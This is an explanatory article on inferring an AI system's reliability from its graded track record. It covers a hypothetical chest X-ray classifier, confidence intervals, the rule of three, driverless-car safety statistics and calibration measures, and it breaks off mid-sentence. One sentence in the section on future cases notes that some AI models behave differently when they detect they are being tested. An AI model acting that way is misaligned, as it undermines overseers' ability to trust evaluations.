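# Judging the trustworthiness of AI systems from the accuracy of their outputs over time

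## What a track record contains and what it is taken to show

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce answers that people can later check. For example, a mailbox owner may find a wanted message in the spam folder, and a hospital may learn what was wrong with a patient. The track record of such a system is the set of its outputs that people have graded as right or wrong, over a stated period and a stated set of inputs. Buyers, regulators and users often have little other evidence, because few of them can work out how a modern neural network arrives at an answer. So they infer that if the system has mostly been right, its next answer is worth relying on.

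An invented example shows the steps of this reasoning. A hospital uses a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to label chest X-rays as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Over one year, the hospital grades 1,000 of the outputs and finds 960 correct. Published evaluations of medical AI contain real counterparts to almost every step.

### From the scan to the entry in the record

A corrupted input is one that misrepresents the thing it stands for, whether through a fault or on purpose. When a hospital takes a chest X-ray, for example, the patient may move, the exposure may be too low, or a clerk may file the image under another patient's name. Such images are scarcer in published records than in hospitals, because researchers tend to remove them. *Application of deep learning methods in the classification of normal and pneumonia* left out scans with motion blur, heavy noise or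 bad exposure, and scans on which foreign objects hid the lungs. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, excluded 68 patients with incomplete or inadequate images and analysed 940 others from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. Excluding poor images is a sensible way to measure how well software reads good ones, but the resulting figure applies only to good images.

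The classifier then computes a score and compares it with a threshold. In the product that Basar and colleagues tested, the manufacturer had set the threshold at 0.50, and a different threshold would have produced different answers from some of the same scores. The network may also have learned a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data without being a sign of it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems. Scans labelled as pneumonia made up 34.2% of the total at one and 1.2% at the other. A network could identify the hospital from the image alone for more than 99.9% of the scans. Ranking scans only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is roughly the chance that a random scan with pneumonia ranks above a random scan without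 it; guessing gives 0.5.) A classifier can therefore get many answers right by recognising the hospital, and the record does not distinguish these from other right answers.

For our patient the output is "pneumonia", which leaves out where in the lungs the suspected disease lies. The software in the study by Basar and colleagues draws a box around each suspected abnormality, and the researchers counted a positive answer as correct only when the box matched the location of a real abnormality. A hospital that stores only the word would count an answer as correct even if the classifier had reacted to a harmless shadow in the healthy lung.

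Next the hospital needs a ground truth, the correct answer against which to grade each output. The obvious choice is the diagnosis at discharge, some days later. Researchers at the University of Utah graded emergency doctors this way. *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* treats the emergency diagnosis as the test and the discharge diagnosis as the truth, though it describes the latter as an "imperfect reference standard". Barbara Jones and her colleagues searched records from more than 100 medical centres of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and found that a pneumonia diagnosis changed between arrival and discharge more than half the time (University of Utah Health, 2024). ASCP's *More Than Half Of Patients Hospitalized For Community-Acquired Pneumonia Have Discordant Diagnoses* (2024) gives the figures as 56.7% discordant and 38.1% with pneumonia recorded at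 both points. A changed diagnosis is not necessarily a mistaken one, since doctors revise their view as test results come in. But a hospital that graded its classifier against the first diagnosis would get quite a different record from one that used the last.

Even with better tests, someone has to choose what counts as a correct answer. In *Rapid molecular detection of respiratory pathogens*, every patient received two reference diagnoses, one from a panel of two specialists who read the medical records and one from high-resolution computed tomography (CT). Because CT reveals disease that an ordinary X-ray cannot show, Basar and colleagues counted a CT finding as a target only if radiologists judged it visible on the X-ray. They concede that some of the software's apparent errors may be errors in that judgement. Their radiologists did at least label the images without seeing the software's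 output. In everyday use, the doctor may see the classifier's answer before she settles on a diagnosis. If that answer sways her, a hospital that grades the classifier against her diagnosis is partly comparing the classifier with its own output.

Finally, a person or program compares the output with the ground truth and marks it right or wrong. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* used language models to help extract the reference answers from radiologists' written reports, so a misread report could be counted as the tool's error. Other outputs enter a record unchecked. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* concerns software that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Out of 5,042 cases, radiologists reviewed the 93 that the software had flagged and a random 107 of the rest. To calculate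 results for the whole set, the evaluators assumed that the other 4,842 negative answers were correct. The random sample gives that assumption some support, but a sample of 107 could easily fail to include a rare miss.

Our patient is in the record because the hospital admitted her and later reached a diagnosis. A man whom the doctors sent home because of a "no pneumonia" result may never come back, and if he was ill after all, the hospital has no record of the error. Basar and colleagues point out that their sample has a similar bias, because it contains only patients whose doctors had also ordered a CT scan, and these were probably sicker than typical X-ray patients.

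### Accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness

Accuracy is the share of graded outputs that were correct, here 960/1,000, or 96%. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", and *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts this definition. In practice, graders can compare outputs only with accepted values, such as a discharge diagnosis.

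Reliability is the probability of a correct output for a stated range of inputs and a stated period. If *f* is the classifier, *X* a scan and *Y* the patient's true condition, then the reliability for a range of patients *D* during a period *T* is

R(D, T) = P( f(X) = Y ), with (X, Y) drawn from D during T.

Accuracy is the share of a system's past outputs that were correct. It is used to estimate reliability, the underlying probability of a correct output, which can't be observed directly. Usage varies, and Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, call the observed share the "success rate" and use "accuracy" for the underlying probability.

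Without *D* and *T* the probability has no definite value. The classifier might, for example, be right on 98% of scans of standing patients and 88% of scans taken at the bedside with a portable machine. If 800 of the year's 1,000 scans were standing and 200 were bedside, the hospital would count 784 + 176 = 960 right answers, or 96%. If the hospital then opens a new ward and half of all scans come from the bedside, the expected share falls to 93%, although the classifier is no worse at either task. Real hospitals differ by more than this. For consolidation, the filling of lung tissue that is a typical X-ray sign of pneumonia, Basar and colleagues found an overall accuracy of 81%. The software correctly cleared between 73% and 92% of the patients without visible consolidation, depending on the hospital. The share of its positive answers that proved correct ranged from 7% to 72%, in part because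 consolidation was much rarer at one hospital than at the others. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory and do not claim to know the causes, but a buyer asking how reliable the product is would need to specify the hospital.

The period matters for a similar reason. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where many early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. A diagnostic model could have been reliable for the first months of the pandemic and unreliable a year later without any change in its code. NIST cites an ISO definition of reliability that specifies both "a given time interval" and "given conditions".

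Trustworthiness means being worth relying on for a stated use. The same classifier might be trustworthy for deciding which X-rays a radiologist reads first and untrustworthy for sending patients home unseen. Perceived trustworthiness is a user's estimate of how trustworthy the system is, and it can be too high or too low. Andrea Ferrario's account of justified credence concerns when that estimate is warranted.

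### From "96% so far" to the next answer

The classifier was right on 960 of 1,000 scans, so the doctor concludes that it has about a 96% chance of being right on scans like the ones in the record. Before relying on its answer for the scan in front of her, she also assumes that this scan is like those and judges that 96% is good enough for what she is about to do.

Under conditions that Grote and colleagues set out, a classifier's record of successes can be used to estimate its probability of success on future cases. Someone must first fix the classifier and then draw test cases at random from a population. The success rate on those cases is then an unbiased estimate of the chance of success on future cases from the same population, meaning that the estimates would average out at the true value over many repetitions. A big discrepancy is improbable with a large sample but still possible,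 because the guarantee applies to the procedure before the draw, and a hospital may have drawn an unrepresentative thousand cases. The guarantee also fails if the hospital used the same scans to choose the classifier, which Grote and colleagues call a "double dip" into the data. If the hospital had tried five products on these 1,000 cases and bought the one with the best score, part of the 96% would be luck.

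Applied to the next patient, the inference rests on four assumptions:

- future inputs resemble past ones;
- the system is unchanged;
- the inputs are sound;
- the grading is right.

Researchers have most directly tested the assumption that new cases will resemble past ones by trying a classifier at another hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network on combined scans from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new scans from those systems and 0.815 on scans from a third, in Indiana. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a steeper fall, with models losing half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a different source. Such losses are common but not inevitable, since Zech and colleagues found significantly worse results elsewhere in three of five comparisons. Inputs can also change within one hospital, sometimes because the classifier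 has done well. Doctors who trust it may start to order X-rays for milder cases, which are harder to read.

A system can change while its name stays the same. The manufacturer may retrain the network, or the hospital's technicians may lower the threshold to catch more cases. Basar and colleagues tested version 1.0 of their product at the default threshold, without retraining or local adjustment, so their results apply to that configuration. They are evidence about a later version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

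An input can resemble earlier inputs and still be unsound. For example, an X-ray filed under the wrong name may look exactly like the thousand before it. The classifier may even read it correctly, but the answer will still be wrong for the named patient. Deliberate corruption can be as hard to notice. Grote and colleagues describe attacks in which someone causes a grave error by altering an image too slightly for a human eye to detect.

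Grading errors can make the accuracy figure too low or too high. If the mistakes in the discharge diagnoses are unrelated to the classifier's own, the hospital will reject more correct answers than it accepts incorrect ones, because most of the answers are correct, and the 96% figure will be too low. If the doctors and the classifier tend to miss the same patients, the figure will be too high.

The count of 960 in 1,000 is compatible with each of these assumptions being true or false, so they need other support. Philosophers who are sympathetic to the inference accept this. Computational reliabilism, which Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek developed for computer simulations, holds that a user may trust a model's output if a reliable process generated it. As Grote and colleagues describe the position, a history of successful use is only one of its four safeguards, alongside formal verification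 and validation, tests under varied conditions, and expert judgement. Grote and colleagues worry that even this is too optimistic, because the safeguards depend on settled standards for using a model, and introducing machine learning into a hospital or a court tends to disrupt those standards.

### What accuracy does not measure

Even a perfectly graded record covers a small part of what people want from a trustworthy system. NIST names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

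- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide that the agency is now revising, lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics. Accuracy contributes to that base but does not replace the other characteristics, and NIST considers a system that is accurate but opaque undesirable.

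Accuracy does not measure fairness, for example. The 40 errors in the hospital's record might be spread evenly over its patients, or they might all concern elderly women, and the accuracy would be 96% in both cases. Accuracy does not measure harm either. A missed pneumonia that delays urgent treatment counts as one error, and so does a false alarm that may lead to a needless course of antibiotics.

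NIST's list does not include intentions, unless one counts accountability, which concerns the people and organisations around a system. A count of right answers does not reveal intentions either. A manufacturer that had tuned its product to the kinds of case it expected hospitals to check could show the same 96% as an honest competitor. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters for trustworthiness, as distinct from reliability. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the debate and describes trust in general as reliance plus some "extra factor". Some of the philosophers it discusses deny that people can or should trust AI systems in this fuller sense, and others defend such trust. Philosophers also disagree about whether trustworthiness belongs to the system itself or to the people and institutions that design, deploy and oversee it. If trustworthiness requires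 the extra factor, more correct diagnoses would not be enough to establish it.

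## Estimating reliability from a count of right and wrong answers

The hospital in the example counted 960 correct answers in 1,000. If it tested the same classifier on another 1,000 scans of the same kind, it would probably count a slightly different number, such as 953 or 966. The 96% accuracy is therefore an estimate of the classifier's reliability with a margin of error, and statisticians have standard ways of calculating that margin.

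### The binomial model

The simplest method treats each graded answer like the toss of a weighted coin. Every scan has the same probability *p* of a correct answer, and the result on one scan has no bearing on the result on any other. The number of correct answers *S* in *n* scans then follows the binomial distribution:

P(S = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* answers are correct. If *p* were exactly 0.96, the hospital would expect 960 correct answers in 1,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.96 × 0.04), or about 6.2. In roughly 95% of such years, it would count between 948 and 972 correct answers.

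The hospital has the opposite problem, since it knows the count and wants to know *p*. A confidence interval is a range of values of *p* that fit the count reasonably well. The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed keeping every *p* for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|0.96 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 1,000)

Solving this for *p* gives a 95% interval from about 94.6% to 97.0%. The hospital would expect 946 correct answers at the lower end, which would make 960 unusually high, and 970 at the upper end, which would make 960 unusually low. Although the interval is narrow, the classifier's error rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 5.4%, and the higher rate would mean nearly twice as many missed or falsely diagnosed pneumonias.

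The hospital has to grade about four times as many scans to halve the width of the interval. With 96 correct answers in 100, the interval runs from 90.2% to 98.4%, and with 9,600 in 10,000 it runs from 95.6% to 96.4%.

The "95%" means that if many hospitals each drew a random sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. The figure assumes that the hospital calculates the interval once, from a sample whose size it chose in advance. A hospital that recalculates every week and reacts to the first bad result needs other tools, such as sequential alarms, because repeated checks produce extra false alarms.

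### Starting from an earlier estimate

Someone who wants a probability for *p* itself can use Bayesian inference. She begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what she believes about *p* before seeing the results, and then revises it in the light of the data. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). The probability of the hospital's results is proportional to p^960 × (1 − p)^40. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution:

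Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + 960, b + 40)

Updating therefore means adding the number of correct answers to *a* and the number of wrong ones to *b*. If the hospital starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of *p* as equally likely, it ends with Beta(961, 41). The mean is 961/1,002, or 95.9%, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 94.6% to 97.0%. These endpoints match Wilson's to one decimal place, but they have a different meaning. Given the prior and the binomial model, there is a 95% probability that *p* lies between them.

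A prior can also include evidence from earlier tests. Suppose the manufacturer had tested the classifier on 200 scans and found 180 correct. A hospital that gives those scans the same weight as its own would start from Beta(180, 20) and end with Beta(1140, 60), which has a mean of 95.0%. A hospital that gives them a tenth of that weight would start from Beta(18, 2) and end with a mean of 95.9%. With 1,000 graded scans, the choice of weight changes the mean by less than one percentage point. It matters far more when failures are so rare that the data contain few or none.

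### When the record contains no failures

Suppose the classifier had been right on all 1,000 scans. Few people would conclude that it can never fail, but they can put an upper limit on how often it fails. Let *q* be the probability of failure on each trial. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − q)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

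n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *q*, ln(1 − q) is almost equal to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 correct answers in a row, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3%. More generally, ruling out a given failure rate takes a run of correct answers long enough that this rate would have produced about three failures. If one failure occurs, the three rises to about 4.7, so the same claim requires over 50% more testing.

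To support a claim that the failure rate is below *q*, a tester needs about 3/q trials without a failure. A rate of one in a thousand requires about 3,000 trials, which is feasible for many products. A rate of one failure per billion hours requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a single machine about 340,000 years, or 10,000 machines running in parallel about 34 years.

Engineers have faced this problem since computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester would wait, on average, more than 1.1 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years to see a failure among 10,000 copies. Even then, one failure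 would be too few for a good estimate.

Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. According to Butler and Finelli, its faults are there from the start, but its inputs arrive unpredictably and some of them trigger a fault, so the failures look random from outside. For the same reason, it makes sense to speak of the reliability of a fixed neural network that always gives the same answer to the same scan.

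Butler and Finelli also examined several ways to avoid the long test. Programmers usually repair a fault when they find one, and a reliability-growth model extrapolates from the falling failure rate to estimate the rate after the last repair. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. Finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another idea is to write two programs separately and have one take over if the other fails. If each failed in one hour out of 100,000, and they failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But no feasible experiment can confirm independence at that level, and two teams of programmers may make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the task.

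Faster testing is more promising for systems that receive inputs slowly. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected wait of 1.3 years. An X-ray classifier resembles this case more than a flight computer does, because it could process years of scans overnight. However, Butler and Finelli point out that the tester must also find out whether each answer is correct. For a chest X-ray, that may require a CT scan or a diagnosis some days later, and running the software faster doesn't make either arrive sooner.

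Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) summarise it as saying that some systems need such high reliability that justifying confidence in them through failure-free testing alone would take an infeasible amount of time. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that one can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

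### How many miles for a driverless car?

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To claim with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least as safe, its maker would need

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. If the maker wanted to show that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers, and some deaths occurred along the way, the RAND method required about 5 billion miles.

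The calculation treats each mile as a separate trial with a constant probability of a fatal event. It also leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it went on the road. For example, the car may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop, and engineers may have verified that system by conventional methods. Simulations and the later records of similarly built systems can also give some reason for confidence.

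Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors include such evidence without claiming to know more than they do. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Zhao and colleagues argue that few assessors could justify one. A uniform prior gives an answer within one mile of RAND's, but it would mean the assessor initially believed there was an even chance that the car would kill someone on more than half of its miles. When the test produces few or no deaths, such unjustified assumptions can heavily influence the result.

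Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less. In their example, the maker aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the assessor states how confident she is, before any road testing, that the maker has succeeded. She also accepts that the rate of fatal events cannot be lower than one in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect. Infinitely many priors satisfy these two conditions, and the method uses the one that leaves her least confident after the test.

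For a record without deaths, the worst prior has a simple form. It places all the favourable probability exactly at the maker's goal and all the doubt just above the human fatality rate. The doubt goes there because a much more dangerous car would soon reveal itself by killing someone, whereas a car slightly worse than a human driver could easily complete many millions of miles without a death. Let *θ* be the assessor's prior confidence, *g* the maker's goal and *q* the human fatality rate. After *n* miles without a death, her confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is at least

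θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (q − g)

An assessor who was 90% confident before any driving needs 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million, while one who was 10% confident needs 476 million. At 50% the formula gives about 273 million, very close to RAND's figure, and at 95% it gives zero because the assessor was already confident enough. The saving therefore comes from the engineering evidence, and a regulator who doubts the maker's simulations or the verification of the backup system has no reason to accept 69 million miles as enough.

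The two approaches also use the word "confidence" differently. RAND's 95% means that a car worse than the human standard would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. The Bayesian 95% is the probability that the car meets the standard. Zhao and colleagues compare the mileages anyway, because people base decisions on both.

Conservative inference is more demanding than RAND's method in other cases. With 43 deaths, an assessor who began with 90% confidence would need about 79 billion miles to support a claim of 20% improvement, compared with 5 billion under RAND's method. She could never claim that the car is better than the maker's original goal, however many miles it drove without a death, because she offered no evidence for a lower rate.

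Zhao and colleagues also consider what happens when the car moves to a new city or receives new software. If it has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is certain that the change will not make it more dangerous, she needs no new miles. If she is 99% sure, she needs about 19 million more. If she is 80% sure, she needs about 170 million, which is more than the original car needed. The original car needed fewer because she had 90% confidence in its engineering, while for the new one she has only her belief that it is no worse than the old one. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a fatal accident can create the same problem, because the maker may have to redesign the car and the earlier data may then be obsolete.

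### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, according to Waymo's safety data, which compare the cars with human drivers in the same areas.

The record on injuries is already large. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The rates for crashes with a serious injury or a death were 0.01 and 0.21, a reduction of 95%. These rates imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can hardly explain that gap, because on the Poisson model that Waymo uses, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine over the same distance.

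The human figures are estimates too. Drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the injury benchmark upwards. It also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo relied on this comparison when it wrote in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. It subtracted the actual number of injury crashes from the expected number and assumed one injured person per crash.

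The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. This supports Waymo's analysis, although the two studies draw on many of the same crashes and both rely on Waymo's mileage figures. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless miles, which are needed to turn a count of crashes into a rate.

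There is less evidence for individual cities. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its charts show a 100% reduction in all three. But these zeros should be read differently, because under the rule of three the upper bound on the crash rate depends on how many miles the cars drove in each city.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Human benchmark (crashes per million miles) | 95% upper bound for Waymo (crashes per million miles) |
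|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record rules out a crash rate as high as the human one by a wide margin, and the Austin record does so narrowly. The Atlanta record is still compatible with a rate above the human benchmark, because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. Waymo had left Atlanta out of these comparisons in its data to December 2025 because it had driven too few miles there.

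Deaths are the hardest outcome to assess. Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is just short of RAND's 275 million, and at its recent pace of about 15 million miles a month, Waymo probably passed that figure in July 2026. But RAND's figure applies to a record without deaths, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. Waymo says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant comparison. With one death, the requirement at the 2013 national rate would rise to about 435 million miles. That rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis.

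The record covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with little or no snow. Waymo has driven too few motorway miles for a comparison, and the data do not include Dallas or Houston, where it opened its service to everyone in August 2026. The benchmark is all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the comparison does not show that a Waymo car is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

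Waymo also combines the miles of many software versions, because each version alone would have too little data. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole programme. But the older miles are evidence about the current version only to the extent that one trusts the new software to be no worse, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of the updated car. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough through a separate review, with its own tests and acceptance criteria, rather than from the crash record.

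### When the answers are not independent

All of these calculations assume that results are independent, but failures often come in groups. A driverless car that enters a sudden storm may make several mistakes in a row, and a classifier that misreads images from one X-ray machine may misread hundreds.

Suppose that the 1,000 scans had come from 50 hospitals, with 20 scans from each, and that someone wants to estimate the classifier's reliability across hospitals in general. Let *ρ* be the intra-hospital correlation, which measures how far results from the same hospital tend to agree. At zero the scans are independent. At one, the classifier gets either all of a hospital's scans right or all of them wrong, so 20 scans contain no more information than a single scan. If each result has variance σ², the variance of the number of correct answers at one hospital is

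20σ² + (20 × 19)ρσ² = 20σ² × (1 + 19ρ)

The first term is the variance of 20 independent results, and the second comes from the pairs that vary together. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor in brackets is 4.8. The 1,000 outputs then carry as much information as about 208 independent ones (1,000/4.8). An accuracy of 96% now gives a 95% interval of roughly 92.4% to 97.9%, more than twice as wide as before.

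More scans from the same hospitals would help very little. At this correlation, 50 hospitals could never provide the equivalent of more than 250 independent results, even with a million scans from each, whereas 1,000 hospitals with one scan each would provide 1,000. A correlation of 0.2 is fairly strong here, since it means the classifier's reliability has a standard deviation of almost nine percentage points across hospitals. But Basar and colleagues found large differences even among four hospitals. Repeated runs of one task pose a similar problem, because a system that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

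If a hospital wants to know only how the classifier performs on its own patients, differences between hospitals do not matter. It should still check for groups of related scans, such as several from the same patient or from the same faulty machine.

Related failures can also create the appearance of a trend. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed disengagements, the occasions on which a test car leaves autonomous mode, in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo had 224, and its rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as a model of independent events would predict. After Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's improvement from zero. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained. Disengagements are a poor measure of safety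 in any case, because a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over.

Dependence between trials is harder to detect when there are no failures. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who doubt that their trials are independent. They allow the probability of a failure to depend on whether the previous trial failed. In some of their scenarios, a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. One explanation is that isolated failures are evidence against clustering, while a clean record could come from one long run of easy conditions. Salako and Zhao also find that if an assessor's confidence before testing is below a certain level, even good results will eventually reduce it. Assuming independence still leads to suitably cautious claims in some cases,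 so they do not conclude that assessors must always drop the assumption.

### Future cases have to resemble past ones

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. It does not account for a change in the mix of cases, such as the extra bedside scans from the hospital's new ward, and a larger sample would not correct for one. Both the rule of three and the Bayesian methods assume that the test cases and later cases follow the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use.

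Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of an AI system whenever its model, instructions or tools change. Some AI models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so behaviour may differ even when the inputs look the same.

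## Calibration of stated confidence

The hospital's 96% is an average over a thousand answers, but a doctor reading one scan wants to know how likely the answer for that scan is to be right. Many classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, such as 99% for one scan and 80% for another. A user can also ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, how sure it is. The hospital can check these numbers against its graded record by collecting all the answers with a stated confidence of 80% and counting how many were right.

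### Comparing confidence with results

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove correct at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give a formal definition. If *f(X)* is the classifier's answer, *Y* the patient's true condition and *C* the stated confidence, then calibration is perfect when

P( f(X) = Y | C = c ) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

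Confidence can take infinitely many values, and no finite record contains enough answers at each of them. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. In the hospital's case, suppose that the classifier uses only two values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 780 | 97.5% |
| 80% | 200 | 180 | 90% |

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the stated confidence. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. Here the point for 99% lies slightly below the diagonal, so the classifier is overconfident on those scans. The point for 80% lies well above it, so the classifier is underconfident on the others. Guo and colleagues warn that such a diagram does not show how many answers each point represents.

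The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and weights each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

= 0.8 × |0.975 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0.90 − 0.80|

= 0.012 + 0.020 = 0.032

On average, the stated confidence is 3.2 percentage points away from the share of correct answers. The classifier's mean confidence (95.2%) and overall accuracy (96%) differ by only 0.8 points, because overconfidence on some scans offsets underconfidence on others. The absolute values in the formula prevent this cancellation between bins. A user who worries about the worst case can look at the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 10 percentage points.

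The ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the hospital put all 1,000 answers into one bin, the error would drop to 0.008. The ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, because chance gaps in either direction add to it. With 20 answers at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still show an average gap of about 7 points. The gaps in the example are too large to be due to chance. If the true rate were 80%, the hospital would expect 160 correct answers out of 200, with a standard deviation of 5.7, but it counted 180.

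### A classifier that always gives 96%

A second classifier could give the same answers as the first but attach a confidence of 96% to every one. Since 96% of the answers are correct, its calibration error on this record would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which answers to check.

Suppose a radiologist has time to check 200 of the 1,000 answers. With the second classifier, she can only pick at random and will find about 8 of the 40 errors. With the first, she can check the 200 answers with 80% stated confidence, which contain 20 errors. The first classifier's confidence has some discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

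Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUC, which appeared earlier as a measure of how well a network ranks scans. Here it is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting as half. The hospital's record contains 960 × 40 = 38,400 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 15,600 of them, and the two are tied in 19,200, so the AUC is

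(15,600 + 9,600) / 38,400 ≈ 0.66

The classifier that always gives 96% has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing. AUC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so the first classifier would keep its 0.66 if it replaced 99% and 80% with 60% and 50%, although its calibration would be very poor.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence *c* and the result *y*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

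B = (1/n) × Σ (c − y)²

Lower scores are better. At 99% confidence, a wrong answer adds 0.98 to the sum and a correct answer adds 0.0001. The first classifier's total is 39.68, which gives a score of about 0.0397.

If every answer in a bin has the same confidence, the score splits exactly into two parts:

B = Σ (n_b / n) × (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² + Σ (n_b / n) × accuracy_b × (1 − accuracy_b)

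The first sum is the calibration score, which is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every bin. The second is the refinement score, which is low when each bin contains almost only right answers or almost only wrong ones. It measures how well the forecaster has separated right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the confidence she assigned to each bin.

| Stated confidence | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
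|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or 80% | 0.0022 | 0.0375 | 0.0397 |
| Always 96% | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.0384 |
| 97.5% or 90% | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |

The classifier that always gives 96% has a better Brier score than the one that helps the radiologist find errors. The useful classifier sorts the scans better, but its miscalibration worsens its score more than the sorting improves it. If the hospital relabels 99% as 97.5% and 80% as 90%, as in the last row, it removes the miscalibration and keeps the sorting. It should check the new labels on fresh scans, because it chose them to fit the current ones.

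The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and she states *c*, her expected score is

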